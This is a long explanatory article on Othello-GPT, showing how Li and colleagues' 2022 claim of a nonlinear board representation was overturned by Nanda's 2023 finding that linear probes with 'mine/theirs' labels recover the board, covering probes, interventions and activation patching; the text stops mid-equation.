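# Linear board-state probes in Othello-GPT: how a 2023 blog post corrected a peer-reviewed claim

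## Othello, Othello-GPT and probes

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. It was trained only on lists of moves, without the rules or any picture of the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) reported in *Emergent World Representations* that the network nonetheless represents the board position, but that only a nonlinear classifier could recover it from the network's internal activity. The paper passed peer review and was accepted for the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. In March 2023, Neel Nanda's blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* showed that a linear classifier recovers the board almost perfectly from the same network. The results differ because Li and colleagues trained their classifiers to label each disc black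 or white, while Nanda's labelled it "mine" or "theirs" from the perspective of the player about to move.

### The game

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an 8 by 8 board with discs that are black on one face and white on the other. In standard notation, columns run from a to h, left to right, and rows from 1 to 8, top to bottom. Brian Rose, the 2001 world champion, sets out the rules in *Othello* (2005). The game starts with four discs in the centre, Black's on e4 and d5 and White's on d4 and e5, and Black moves first. A player moves by placing a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between the new disc and another of the player's own. All the discs caught this way flip. A move that flips nothing is illegal, and a player with no legal move passes. The game ends when neither player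 can move, and the player with more discs wins.

Rose gives a position in which White holds f2 through f7 and Black holds f1. When Black plays f8, all six white discs turn black, including the one on f2, six squares away. A white disc on e6 stays white, even though black discs now surround it, because no line from f8 traps it.

A transcript of a game lists the squares in the order in which the players filled them. It does not mark which discs flipped, and anyone who wants the position has to work the flips out. Rose's example of an opening shows how quickly this becomes involved:

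| Move | Player | Square | Discs that flip | Colour of e5 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | f5 | e5 | black |
| 2 | White | f6 | e5 | white |
| 3 | Black | e6 | e5 | black |
| 4 | White | f4 | e4, f5 | black |
| 5 | Black | e3 | e4 | black |
| 6 | White | c5 | d5, e5 | white |

The disc on e5 changes colour four times in six moves, but e5 never appears in the transcript because the four centre squares are full from the start. The last change comes from a move two squares away, and it happens only because f5 is white at that moment, which depends on move 4. The transcript makes it easy to tell whether a square is occupied, because a square stays full once a player has moved there, but the colour of its disc can depend on almost every later move.

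A short program handles this by keeping a board and updating it after each move. Othello-GPT is a transformer, a kind of network with a fixed number of layers, so it cannot loop in that way. It has eight layers, and games can run to 60 moves.

### The network

Li and colleagues built Othello-GPT, a very small network of the GPT type, the design behind large language models. A language model takes a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Othello-GPT does the same with sequences of moves. It has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The network has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each, and it represents each move internally as a vector of 512 numbers. An attention head lets the computation at one move draw on earlier moves.

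Training began from random weights, and nothing in the setup indicated that the board had squares or which squares were neighbours. Gradient descent then adjusted the weights so that the network gave more probability to the move that came next in each game.

Othello-GPT has two versions. Li and colleagues trained the "synthetic" version on 20 million generated games of legal but otherwise random moves. Almost nothing about the next move in these games is predictable except that it will be legal, so a network does well by spreading its probability over the legal moves. They trained the "championship" version on games between human players, using about 140,000 games from two online archives and holding back a fifth for validation. Those players were trying to win, so their games reflect strategy as well as the rules, but the synthetic set has more than a hundred times as many games.

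Li and colleagues tested the networks on games not used in training, checking at each step whether the most probable predicted move was legal. It was illegal 0.01% of the time for the network trained on synthetic games, 5.17% for the one trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network.

Memory cannot account for this. The Othello game tree has an estimated 10^58 or so lines of play, and 20 million games cover only a tiny fraction of them. Li and colleagues also trained a network on 20 million games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of the tree. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. Different move orders can lead to the same position, as they point out, so the test rules out memory of sequences but not all overlap between the boards. Later work, including Nanda's, has mostly used the synthetic version, and "Othello-GPT" without qualification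 usually means that one.

### Probes

The vector of 512 numbers that the network carries for each move is its residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a learned vector for the token, and every layer reads it and adds something to it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, the workshop paper that followed the blog post, write a layer as two additions. In slightly simplified notation:

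x′ = x + Att₁(x) + … + Att₈(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Att₁ to Att₈ are the attention heads, which also take in the streams of earlier moves. MLP is a multilayer perceptron, which transforms each move's vector separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into 60 scores, one for each possible move.

A probe is a separate, much smaller classifier that takes this vector at some chosen layer and predicts a property of the input. Here the property is the state of one square after the moves so far, and a program that replays the game supplies the correct answer. The weights of Othello-GPT stay fixed while the probe trains. A linear probe has the form

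p(x) = softmax(Wx)

where W is a matrix that turns the 512 numbers into three scores, one for each possible state of the square, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Each score is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers. Put geometrically, each of the three rows of W is a direction in the 512-dimensional space, and the score measures how far the activation vector extends along it. A full set of linear probes for 64 squares at one layer has 98,304 weights.

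A nonlinear probe, in the form that Li and colleagues used, puts one hidden layer in between:

p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding it lets the probe respond to combinations of conditions, which a weighted sum alone cannot always do.

### What a successful probe shows

A nonlinear probe's hidden layer lets it do its own computation, so a low error rate might reflect the probe's work and not the network's. Nanda gives the extreme case of using a much more powerful model as the "probe", which could extract the input moves and then calculate the board from scratch. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that this was why the 2022 result did not impress her at first. The activations might contain only a compressed copy of the move list, which a strong enough nonlinear probe, but not a linear one,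 could decode and use to work out each square.

The worry is especially serious in Othello because the moves completely determine the position. Any activations from which the moves can be recovered therefore contain the whole board, in the information-theoretic sense. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions that have leaked into training data, makes the general point that a sufficiently expressive probe recovers any property computable from the input, so its accuracy means little without a baseline.

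Some researchers instead want the strongest probe available. In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reports the argument of Tiago Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation holds about a property. That seems right for measuring information, but the amount of information is not very interesting for Othello-GPT, because a layer that only passed on the moves would hold all the information about the board. The interesting question is whether the network has turned the moves into a board that its later layers can use, and the simplicity of the probe matters a great deal for answering it.

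To check how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a control task with randomised labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising them. They defined "selectivity" as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. When they probed language models for parts of speech, linear probes had similar accuracy to probes with hidden layers but were more selective.

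Li and colleagues used a different control, a randomly initialised network with the same architecture. Such a network still carries information about the moves in scrambled form, so a probe on it shows how much of the board the probe can work out without help from training. Their nonlinear probes got about 26% of squares wrong on the random network and, at the best layer, under 2% on the trained one. Most of the accuracy must therefore come from something that training added. The comparison does not show what that is. Training might have produced only a simpler set of features, from which the probe's hidden layer computes the board in one more step.

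A linear probe's failure is even harder to interpret than its success. If the probe does badly, the property as the experimenter labelled it is not linearly decodable at that layer. The network may still represent that property, or a closely related one that would need different labels.

### Interventions

Even a perfect probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov's review treats this as a main limitation of probing, because researchers train the probe after the network is finished, and the probe's success shows only a correlation between activations and a property. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then confirm with causal interventions or other methods.

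An intervention changes the activations while the network is running. In the Othello experiments, the researcher gives the network a partial game, alters the residual stream partway through the network so that the probe's output becomes a different board (usually with one disc flipped), and runs the remaining layers. If the network's predictions match the legal moves on the altered board, the representation the probe found has a causal role. For the baseline, called a null intervention, the researcher leaves the activations unchanged and scores the predictions against the altered board.

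Kenneth Li illustrated the logic with a parable in a 2023 essay for The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, and thanked his co-author Martin Wattenberg for it. A crow outside a window hears two people call out their Othello moves and begins to call out legal moves of its own. One day the players find birdseed on the windowsill, arranged in the pattern of the current position. Finding this pattern corresponds to a successful probe. Then one of them rearranges the seeds, and the crow announces a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. This is strong evidence that the crow uses the seeds to choose its moves.

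### The linear representation hypothesis

Whether a linear probe can read the board matters beyond Othello because of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks represent features (properties of the input that they compute) as directions in activation space. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trace it to a 2013 paper by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues. The hypothesis concerns how a network represents a feature once it has been computed, so the computation itself can be nonlinear. It is still a hypothesis, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the effort to reverse-engineer the internal workings of networks), lists it among the field's "core hypotheses".

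If it holds, reverse-engineering becomes much more tractable, and the reason is mostly arithmetic. The residual stream is a sum: the embedding, plus the output of every attention head and every MLP block so far. Write it as x = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. If a feature corresponds to a direction w, its strength is the dot product w·x, and this splits exactly:

w·x = w·c₁ + w·c₂ + … + w·cₙ

With a linear readout, an analyst can see how much each component contributed to the feature and trace the computation back from there. There is no general way to divide a nonlinear readout among the components. For example, ReLU(3 − 2) is 1, but ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3.

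The hypothesis also makes interventions simpler, because one can change a feature by moving the activation vector along a single direction, without searching for a new vector that satisfies a complicated probe. Nanda adds that linear features are natural for such networks, which consist largely of matrix multiplications, because a matrix can pick out any combination of features that lie along directions. However, when a network has so many features that their directions overlap, projecting onto one direction also picks up some of the other features.

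The 2022 result seemed to conflict with this. Nonlinear probes had recovered the board state where linear probes failed, and interventions through the nonlinear probes changed the network's moves. Nanda saw two possible explanations. The network might represent the board nonlinearly and compute with that representation directly, or it might represent simpler features linearly, from which the probe computed the board. He guessed the second, but considered the success of the interventions moderate evidence against it.

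## The 2022 paper: a board only nonlinear probes could read

### Evidence from behaviour alone

The idea that a network could track a board from move lists is older than Othello-GPT. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained transformers on chess games recorded as each move's starting and ending squares. A bishop's move from f1 to b5 is written f1b5 and split into two tokens, f1 and b5. The networks had the dimensions of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers, but started from random weights. The largest training set held 200,000 games.

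This notation allows a test that needs no probe. Toshniwal and colleagues gave the network the first part of a game, added the token f1, and checked which square it predicted as most likely to come next. Suppose that f1 holds a bishop and g2 a pawn of the same colour. If the top prediction is g1, the network has probably misidentified the piece on f1, because bishops move only diagonally. If it is g2, the network has probably missed the pawn.

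A variant of the test checks whether the network can locate a piece. During training, the researchers inserted the letter of the moving piece before a random 15% of the moves. At test time, they could end a partial game with N, for knight, and check whether the network continued with the square of a knight that the player to move could legally move.

They ran these tests on 1,000 positions, each 51 to 100 moves into a game that the network had not seen. With 200,000 training games, the network always gave a correct square for the type of piece that moved next in the real game, and it gave one 99.6% of the time for other types. In the test with starting squares, a network trained without the extra letters gave a legal ending square 97.7% of the time for the piece that moved next in the real game and 91.9% of the time for other pieces. With only 15,000 training games, these figures fell to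 74.0% and 65.5%. The network also relied on moves from much earlier in the game. When Toshniwal and colleagues limited a network trained on 50,000 games to the latest 50 tokens, its legal-move accuracy dropped from 92.9% to 86.0%.

They avoided trained probes partly because each task would need its own and because a probe's complexity can affect the conclusions. So their tests could not show how the network stores the position. Li and colleagues name this work as a major motivation for their own. They accept it as strong evidence that transformers build an internal board, but point out that it did not investigate what form the board takes. To find out, they trained Othello-GPT and put probes on its activations.

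### Probing every layer

Li and colleagues released the paper in October 2022, and ICLR later chose it for an oral presentation. They trained a separate probe for each of the 64 squares at each of the eight layers to classify the square as black, white or empty. They trained on 80% of the pairs of activation vector and square state and measured the error on the other 20%.

According to the paper, whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the input, so colour is the difficult part of predicting the three labels.

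The table gives the percentage of squares that the probes got wrong after each layer, counting from 1:

| Layer | Linear, random weights | Linear, championship | Linear, synthetic | Nonlinear, random weights | Nonlinear, championship | Nonlinear, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
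| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

The linear probes did poorly everywhere. Their lowest error was 20.4%, after layer 3 of the synthetic network, and training the network lowered their error by at most about 7 percentage points compared with random weights. The nonlinear probes' error on the synthetic network fell with almost every layer, from 11.3% to 1.7%, then rose after the last one. This pattern would fit a network that works out the board over several layers and then, near the output, uses the space for its move prediction.

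Adding a hidden layer to the probe lowered the error by 10.6 to 20.5 points on the synthetic network, depending on the layer probed, but by only 1.2 to 2.5 points on the random network. Li and colleagues repeated the probe experiments 100 times with different random seeds, and the standard deviations never exceeded 0.1 points, so these differences are not noise.

The natural baseline for judging an error of 20% is a probe that always answers "empty". The paper gives two error rates for this probe, 52.95% in the main text and 47% in a footnote. They add up to almost 100%, so one of them is probably the accuracy. Counting discs favours the figure in the main text. The board starts with four discs and gains one with each move, so it holds 34 on average over the first 59 moves of a full game. "Empty" is then wrong for 34 of the 64 squares, or 53%.

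A more demanding baseline is a probe that always identifies the occupied squares but guesses their colour at random. It would get half of that 53% wrong, or about 26.5%. All the probes on the random network have error rates close to this, which suggests that they recovered occupancy and almost nothing about colour. If the probes on the synthetic network also got occupancy right, then the linear ones at their best gave the correct colour for only about 62% of discs, and the nonlinear ones for about 97%. Nearly the whole gap between the two kinds of probe therefore concerns black and white, the two labels that Nanda's blog post later replaced.

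An appendix reports that nonlinear probes with more hidden units were more accurate. Li and colleagues also sorted squares by how many moves had passed since their state last changed. Probes of moderate size were less accurate on squares that had just changed or had stayed the same for a long time than on those in between. They took this to mean that the network is uncertain around the time of a change and later partly loses the information.

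In an essay for The Gradient, Kenneth Li also examined the geometry of the probes. Each square's probe contains a vector that acts as a rough prototype for that square. Li reduced the 64 vectors to three dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the points vary most, and drew lines between the points for neighbouring squares. For the trained network, the result resembles the Othello grid, bent like a cloth draped over a ball. For the random network it does not, so the trained network must have learned the layout from the move sequences.

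### Changing the board inside the network

To test whether Othello-GPT uses this board, the researchers changed it while the network was running. The procedure works on the vector for the latest move:

1. Run the network on a partial game as far as some starting layer, and take the vector x that comes out.
2. Choose a square and a new state for it, for example a black disc on e6 where the real game has a white one.
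3. Compute a loss L, the cross-entropy between the probe's output for that square and the new state. It is large as long as the probe gives "black" a low probability.
4. Change x slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat until the probe's output is "black".
5. Run the next layer on the changed vector, then apply steps 3 and 4 to its output with that layer's probe. Continue in this way to the last layer.

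Step 4 is gradient descent:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where α is the size of the step. Unlike in training, the weights of both the network and the probe stay fixed, and only the activation vector moves.

Step 5 is necessary because the intervention doesn't change the vectors for earlier moves. Attention heads in later layers still read those vectors, which contain information about the original position. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped the disc on c4 after layer 5, but the probe for layer 6 gave the old colour again. This stopped happening once they repeated the change in the following layers.

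Changing the output of five layers, starting at layer 4, gave the best results. The early layers do not yet hold a reliable board, so changing them does damage, while starting too late leaves too few layers to turn the new board into new moves.

Gradient descent might also change the probe's output for squares that should stay the same. To prevent this, the researchers added a loss term that penalized such changes. On the natural boards (described below), when the intervention started from layer 5, the average error was 0.22 without the penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it, depending on its weight. They concluded that the penalty did not clearly help.

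### The benchmark

Flipping a single disc changes the set of legal moves by only about two squares on average, so checking only the network's most probable move would reveal little. Li and colleagues therefore compared the network's predictions with the whole set of legal moves. If the altered board had N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. For example, if there are eight legal moves and the network's top eight include seven of them, one prediction is illegal and one legal move is missing, so the error is 2. The two counts are always equal, so the error is always even.

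The benchmark has 2,000 cases, each with a partial game, a square and a new state for that square. The altered board could arise in a legal game in the 1,000 "natural" cases but not in the 1,000 "unnatural" ones, for example because the discs form two separate blocks.

| Boards | Null intervention | Gradient intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unnatural | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The figures are average errors per board. Since any mistake adds at least 2 errors, an average of 0.12 means that the network's top moves matched the legal moves exactly on at least 94% of the natural boards. They did so on at least 97% of the unnatural boards. Two other measures, the F₁ score and the divergence between the network's probabilities and an even spread over the legal moves, gave similar results.

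The unnatural boards make the result much more convincing. No sequence of legal moves leads to them, so the network could not have predicted the legal moves correctly from learned patterns of which moves tend to follow which others. The later layers must have computed the legal moves from the changed activations.

The same technique produces the paper's "latent saliency maps", which colour each square by how much changing that square alone lowers the probability of a move the network predicts. For the synthetic network, the strongly coloured squares were almost always the ones that make the move legal, meaning the opponent's discs in the captured line and the player's own disc at the far end. The championship network's maps also coloured many other squares, which makes sense because that network had strategy to learn as well. The maps largely miss the captured discs when a move captures along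 two lines, because breaking one line leaves the move legal.

### "Nonlinear in an essential way"

Li and colleagues inferred from the failure of the linear probes that if the network represents the board at all, the representation "does not have a simple linear form". They refer to an "emergent nonlinear internal representation of the board state" in the abstract and write in the conclusion that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

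The argument for this is good. Linear probes failed at every layer, so no layer seemed to contain a direction for "black" or "white" on a given square. Probes with one hidden layer succeeded on the trained network but not on the randomly initialised one, so they could not have been computing the colours from just any encoding of the moves. When the researchers changed the activations so that the nonlinear probes gave a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to match.

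The last result was the most persuasive, because gradient descent could easily have failed here. It can move the vector anywhere in 512 dimensions, and such methods often find changes that fool a classifier but have no other meaning. If the probes had been computing something the network did not use, the altered vectors would most likely have changed the probes' output and either left the moves unchanged or scrambled them. Nanda distrusted the method for much this reason, but still considered the result very strong evidence that the probes had found something real that the network uses.

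But what they had found could still be either of the two things Nanda described, a nonlinear code or a set of simpler linear features. In a nonlinear code, for example, values near either end of some direction in activation space might stand for a black disc and values in the middle for a white one. No weighted sum can pick out both ends at once, but a probe with a hidden layer easily can. If the code were nonlinear, the later layers of Othello-GPT would have to work out legal moves directly from it.

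The other explanation is that simpler features lie along ordinary directions, and the probe's hidden layer combines them into a colour. The interventions would also succeed in this case, because gradient descent has to change those features to change the probe's output. If the model's later layers use the same features, the model's predictions change as well.

The experiments showed that the activations contain the board information and that it affects the moves, but not how it is encoded. The claim about its encoding rested only on the linear probes, which Li and colleagues had trained with a single set of labels. They repeated the experiment at eight layers and with 100 random seeds, which ruled out chance but could not reveal a problem with the labels, because the labels were the same every time.

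### Reception before March 2023

Most early readers were interested in whether the network had a model of the board at all. Kenneth Li's January 2023 essay for The Gradient presented the work as evidence that language models develop "world models" and rely on them to generate sequences. The essay described the probes as small two-layer classifiers and drew no conclusion from the failure of linear ones.

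The same month, gjm's *Large language models learn to represent the world* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, summarised the paper and did mention the linear probes. gjm took their failure to suggest that the model did not simply use a separate neuron for each square. This conclusion is weaker than the paper's, since a feature can lie along a direction that involves many neurons.

gjm also put forward a sceptical argument and admitted to having no answer to it. In most positions, the legal moves give away a good deal of the board. Any network that can predict legal moves will therefore have activations from which one can partly reconstruct the position, and the probes might be doing no more than that. In that case the interventions would in effect change the list of legal moves, and the network's predictions would naturally change with it.

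Two things count against the idea that the probes worked backwards from the legal moves. First, with ten empty squares left there are at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of legal moves, while the 54 discs on the board can be coloured in vastly more ways. A probe that relied on the legal moves would therefore get many discs wrong late in the game, which is hard to reconcile with an average error of 1.7%. Second, the paper's appendix reports that when Li and colleagues intervened only in the deepest layers, the probes' output changed but the network had too few layers left to adapt its moves. If the probes had been reading off the legal moves, changing their output there should have changed the moves too.

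The comments on gjm's post were mostly about why the championship network made illegal predictions about 5% of the time. gjm had first guessed that the network was too small to learn both the rules and good strategy. One commenter suggested that expert games might be compatible with several sets of rules, because strong players never make many of the legal moves. gjm came to think the much smaller number of training games was the more likely cause, and regretted that nobody had trained a network on a synthetic set of the same size.

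Another commenter, who had trained GPT-2 on chess, pointed out that a network can predict an illegal move even if it has learned the rules. It has to reconstruct the board from the list of moves, so it may apply the right rules to the wrong position. The probe results are consistent with this explanation, since the best nonlinear probes got 9.4% of squares wrong on the championship network and 1.7% on the synthetic one. They don't prove it, because the championship network may have learned both the board and the rules less well.

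By March the work had become part of a wider argument about whether language models do more than imitate text. *Against LLM reductionism* (2023), an essay that links to gjm's summary, argues against calling these models "just" pattern matchers or autocomplete engines, on the grounds that they can contain and use representations of the world. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), edited from a November 2022 talk, the philosopher David Chalmers considers the objection that language models are "stochastic parrots", which model text and not the world, and therefore lack something that many theories of consciousness require. He replied that minimising prediction error may itself require a model of the world, and cited Othello-GPT as some evidence that such models exist. His argument does not depend on whether the board is represented linearly, and his short description of the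 finding does not mention the question.

Whether the representation was linear mattered to people who wanted to reverse-engineer networks. Nanda learned only after finishing the experiments that Chris Olah, a prominent interpretability researcher, and Martin Wattenberg, one of the paper's authors, had discussed the question independently. As Nanda understood it, Olah had predicted that the probe was doing computation on top of an underlying linear representation, while Wattenberg thought the network had learned a nonlinear one.

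## The March 2023 blog post: a linear board

Nanda got the main results of his post in about 20 hours over two and a half days, as an experiment in doing research quickly. Writing them up took much longer. The post describes the research in order, including the dead ends, so readers can see how he arrived at the new labels. He worked on the synthetic network, which Li and colleagues had released along with their code and data.

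### A suspicion about the tools

The 2022 paper's methods seemed "too" powerful to Nanda. He thought that anyone who understood how a network stores something should be able to find it with a linear probe and change it with a linear edit. If Othello-GPT had a feature for a black disc on some square, he expected that feature to have a direction. He called the failure of the linear probes weird for this reason in a later interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*.

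Nanda explored the network itself instead of taking apart a trained nonlinear probe to see what its hidden layer computed, which looked tedious. He had already released a version of Othello-GPT for TransformerLens, his library for recording and changing a transformer's activations. An update dated 13 February 2023 in *Othello World*, the code repository for the 2022 paper, mentions the release.

He began by measuring how much each layer contributed to the scores of legal and illegal moves. A move's score is roughly a linear readout of the final residual stream, so it can be split into contributions from each component. The MLPs of layers 5 and 6 and the attention heads of layer 7 contributed the most. The post counts layers from 0, so layer 7 is the last of the eight.

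Nanda also plotted which earlier moves each attention head drew on. Some heads drew on only every other move, the ones made by the same player as the latest move. He recognised only later that this was the first hint of the answer.

### Changing one move

To get further, he turned to activation patching, which compares two runs of a network on almost identical inputs:

1. Choose two inputs that differ in one detail, and an output score that differs between them.
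2. Run the network on both and store the activations.
3. Run it on one of the inputs again, but replace a single activation with the stored value from the other run.
4. Measure how far the score moves towards its value in the other run, and repeat for other activations.

A network does many things at once on any input. Because the two inputs are nearly identical, most of this activity is the same in both runs, so patching a component has little effect unless it processes the detail that differs.

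Such a pair of inputs is hard to find in Othello because changing an early move changes the board and can make later moves illegal. Nanda saw no principled solution, so he changed the latest move. He took the first 30 moves of an arbitrary game and replaced the last one, H0, with G0. (The post labels the squares from A0 to H7, so its labels don't match standard notation.) The next player can legally play C0 after H0 but not after G0, so the score for C0 measures how the network uses this one difference.

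He put the results on a scale from 0, for no change, to 1, for full recovery:

recovery = (s_patched − s_G0) / (s_H0 − s_G0)

Here, s is the score for C0 in the patched run and the two original runs. If the score were 10 after H0 and 2 after G0, a patch that raised it from 2 to 8 would have a recovery of 0.75.

When Nanda patched the outputs of whole layers, the MLPs of layers 0, 5 and 6 had large effects. The MLP of layer 4 and the attention heads of layer 7 had smaller ones, and the rest had none. He expected attention heads to be easier to understand than MLPs, but he learned nothing useful from comparing their behaviour in the two runs. The neurons were more promising, because only about ten of them made much difference to the score for C0.

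A neuron here is one hidden unit of an MLP. It computes a single number from the residual stream and adds a fixed vector, multiplied by that number, back to the stream. Othello-GPT has 2,048 in each layer, about 16,000 in total, which was too many to patch one by one. Nanda patched those whose activations differed most between the runs, and he did it in both directions:

- **From the G0 run into the H0 run.** This tests whether the network needs the neuron's original value. No single neuron turned out to be necessary, although some in layer 7 had a small effect.
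- **From the H0 run into the G0 run.** This tests whether the neuron's value is enough to bring the move back. Several neurons had a clear effect, and neuron 1393 of layer 5 recovered about 75% of the difference by itself.

The two results are compatible if the network has backups for individual neurons. Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT with dropout, which switches off random activations during training and so discourages the network from depending on any one of them. Removing one neuron then does little harm, even if adding it has a large effect.

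The 75% was also much larger than the neuron's direct contribution to the score for C0. Most of the remaining effect must have come through later layers, which receive the neuron's output in the residual stream. Nanda saw changes in several layer 6 neurons and in the layer 7 MLP. He suspected that the layer 7 change was a side effect of dropout and did not pursue it.

### Neuron 1393

Nanda then ran the network on 50 games, about 3,000 moves, to find out when this neuron is active. He looked at the 30 moves on which its activation was highest. In some of these positions D1 was black and E2 white, and in others the colours were reversed. Within a game the neuron tended to be active on every other move, on the odd moves in some games and the even moves in others.

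He first averaged the 30 boards, with 1 for a black disc, −1 for a white disc and 0 for an empty square. This hid the pattern, because a square that is black in half of the positions and white in the other half averages 0, just like one that is always empty. He then multiplied the boards by 1 and −1 on alternate moves, so that the sign showed whether a disc belonged to the player about to move. This made it clear that in the positions where the neuron was most active, D1 always held an opponent's disc and E2 always held one of the player's own.

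| Player to move | D1 | E2 | Relative labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | white | black | D1 theirs, E2 mine |
| White | black | white | D1 theirs, E2 mine |

C0, D1 and E2 are adjacent squares on a diagonal. If C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine, then playing C0 is legal because it traps the disc on D1. The neuron's output strongly raises the score for C0, as expected if it detects this case.

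The changed move mattered because G0 lies on another diagonal, which runs through F1 and E2. A disc played on G0 can therefore flip E2, while a disc played on H0 can't flip D1 or E2. If G0 flipped E2, the player about to move lost the disc at the far end of the line, and C0 was no longer legal along it.

The neuron detects one pattern under relative labels, but under absolute labels it has to detect two opposite patterns, depending on whose turn it is. Nanda looked at the most active neurons in each layer and found a few more that made sense only on the flipped board, which suggested a general rule.

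But the interpretation of neuron 1393 is incomplete. Nanda compared its activations on positions with and without the pattern. Almost all the high activations came from positions with the pattern, but many positions with the pattern also produced negative activations, so the pattern seems necessary but not sufficient for a high activation. The neuron also slightly raises the score for D1, which makes little sense if D1 is occupied whenever the neuron is active. Nanda thought the neuron might detect a narrower pattern but left the question open.

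### One probe for each player

He next wrote in his research notes, "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based". He guessed that the network tracks discs relative to the player about to move, so a probe trained on every move with fixed colour labels would have to be nonlinear to undo the switch in perspective each turn.

At that point Nanda thought in terms of the "next" and "previous" player. He credits the later labels, "mine" and "theirs", to Chris Olah. His instinct was to check more neurons first, but he was late for work and the idea would be important if it was right, so he went straight to training a linear probe, which he had never done before.

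He avoided relabelling the boards by training separate probes on odd and even moves, keeping the labels black, white and empty. It is always Black's turn in the odd probe's positions, so "black" means "mine" and "white" means "theirs". For the even probe, the meanings are reversed. Splitting the moves therefore has the same effect as changing the labels as long as nobody passes, and he had left out games with passes. He also trained a probe on all moves together.

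The rest of the setup was simple:

- **Data:** about four million synthetic games, far more than he needed.
- **Layer:** the residual stream after layer 6, chosen because it seemed late enough for the board to be there.
- **Moves:** all except the first five and the last five of each game, where the network behaves differently. On the first move, for example, the residual stream is about 20 times as long a vector as on any other.
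- **Training:** ordinary logistic regression, which adjusts the probe's weights to give the correct label a higher probability.

The probes were almost perfectly accurate on 100 games, or about 5,000 moves, again without the beginnings and ends. Nanda also found that the odd probe did fairly well on even moves without further training when he swapped its outputs for black and white, although it was less accurate on the corners. The even probe likewise transferred to odd moves.

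The two probes learned almost exactly opposite directions, as one would expect if the network has a single direction for "mine" versus "theirs". The "mine" end of that direction corresponds to black on Black's turn and white on White's turn. If the network had separate sets of directions for the two players, there would be no reason to expect them to be opposites.

The odd probe also worked well on the output of layer 4, which it was not trained on, and less well on layers 3 and 7. So the network has apparently computed the board state by layer 4 and keeps it in much the same form for the next few layers.

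Nanda noted that his task was probably a bit easier than that of Li and colleagues, who he believed had included the moves at the beginning and end of the game. He left out 10 of the 59 moves that the network receives in a full game, but this can't explain the whole difference in results. Even if the 2022 linear probes had got every square wrong on those ten moves and none on the others, their average error would have been only 17%. Their lowest error was 20.4%, so they must also have made mistakes in the middle of the game, where the new probes made almost none.

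### Two directions for each square

A probe has one direction for each of the three labels, but it needs only two, because adding the same number to all three scores doesn't change the probabilities. From the odd probe, where black is "mine", Nanda calculated a colour direction m and an emptiness direction b for each square:

m = w_black − w_white

b = w_empty − ½ w_black − ½ w_white

He then scaled both to length 1. The dot product m·x is positive if the square holds one of the player's own discs and negative if it holds one of the opponent's. He admitted that his choice of b was not very principled.

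These directions gave him another way to check neuron 1393. A neuron's input weights form a vector that determines what part of the residual stream it responds to. Comparing that vector with the probe directions gave the same pattern as the positions where the neuron was most active, with the added condition that C0 is empty. The probe directions accounted for 64% of the neuron's input weights, so something else must affect it too. This might be related to the unexplained negative activations.

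When Nanda examined a group of neurons in layer 4, many seemed to mark a single square as empty. He found this odd, because attention heads can work out very early which squares are empty from the moves played so far. The neurons' output vectors matched the directions for move scores even better than the emptiness direction, with cosine similarities of about 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. The neurons were probably raising the scores of moves. Only an empty square can be a legal move, so a probe that reads a late layer can learn to recognise emptiness partly from the partially computed move scores in that layer.

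This is a general weakness of probing, and it affected emptiness more than colour. The colour directions still worked in an earlier layer, where he used them to change the board.

### Negating one coordinate

The intervention of Li and colleagues had used gradient descent on the activations at several layers. Nanda tried what he considered the dumbest possible version. He took the residual stream x after layer 4 for the latest move, chose a square, and reversed the sign of the coordinate along its colour direction. In symbols, with m of length 1 and a scale s:

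x′ = x − (1 + s)(m·x) m

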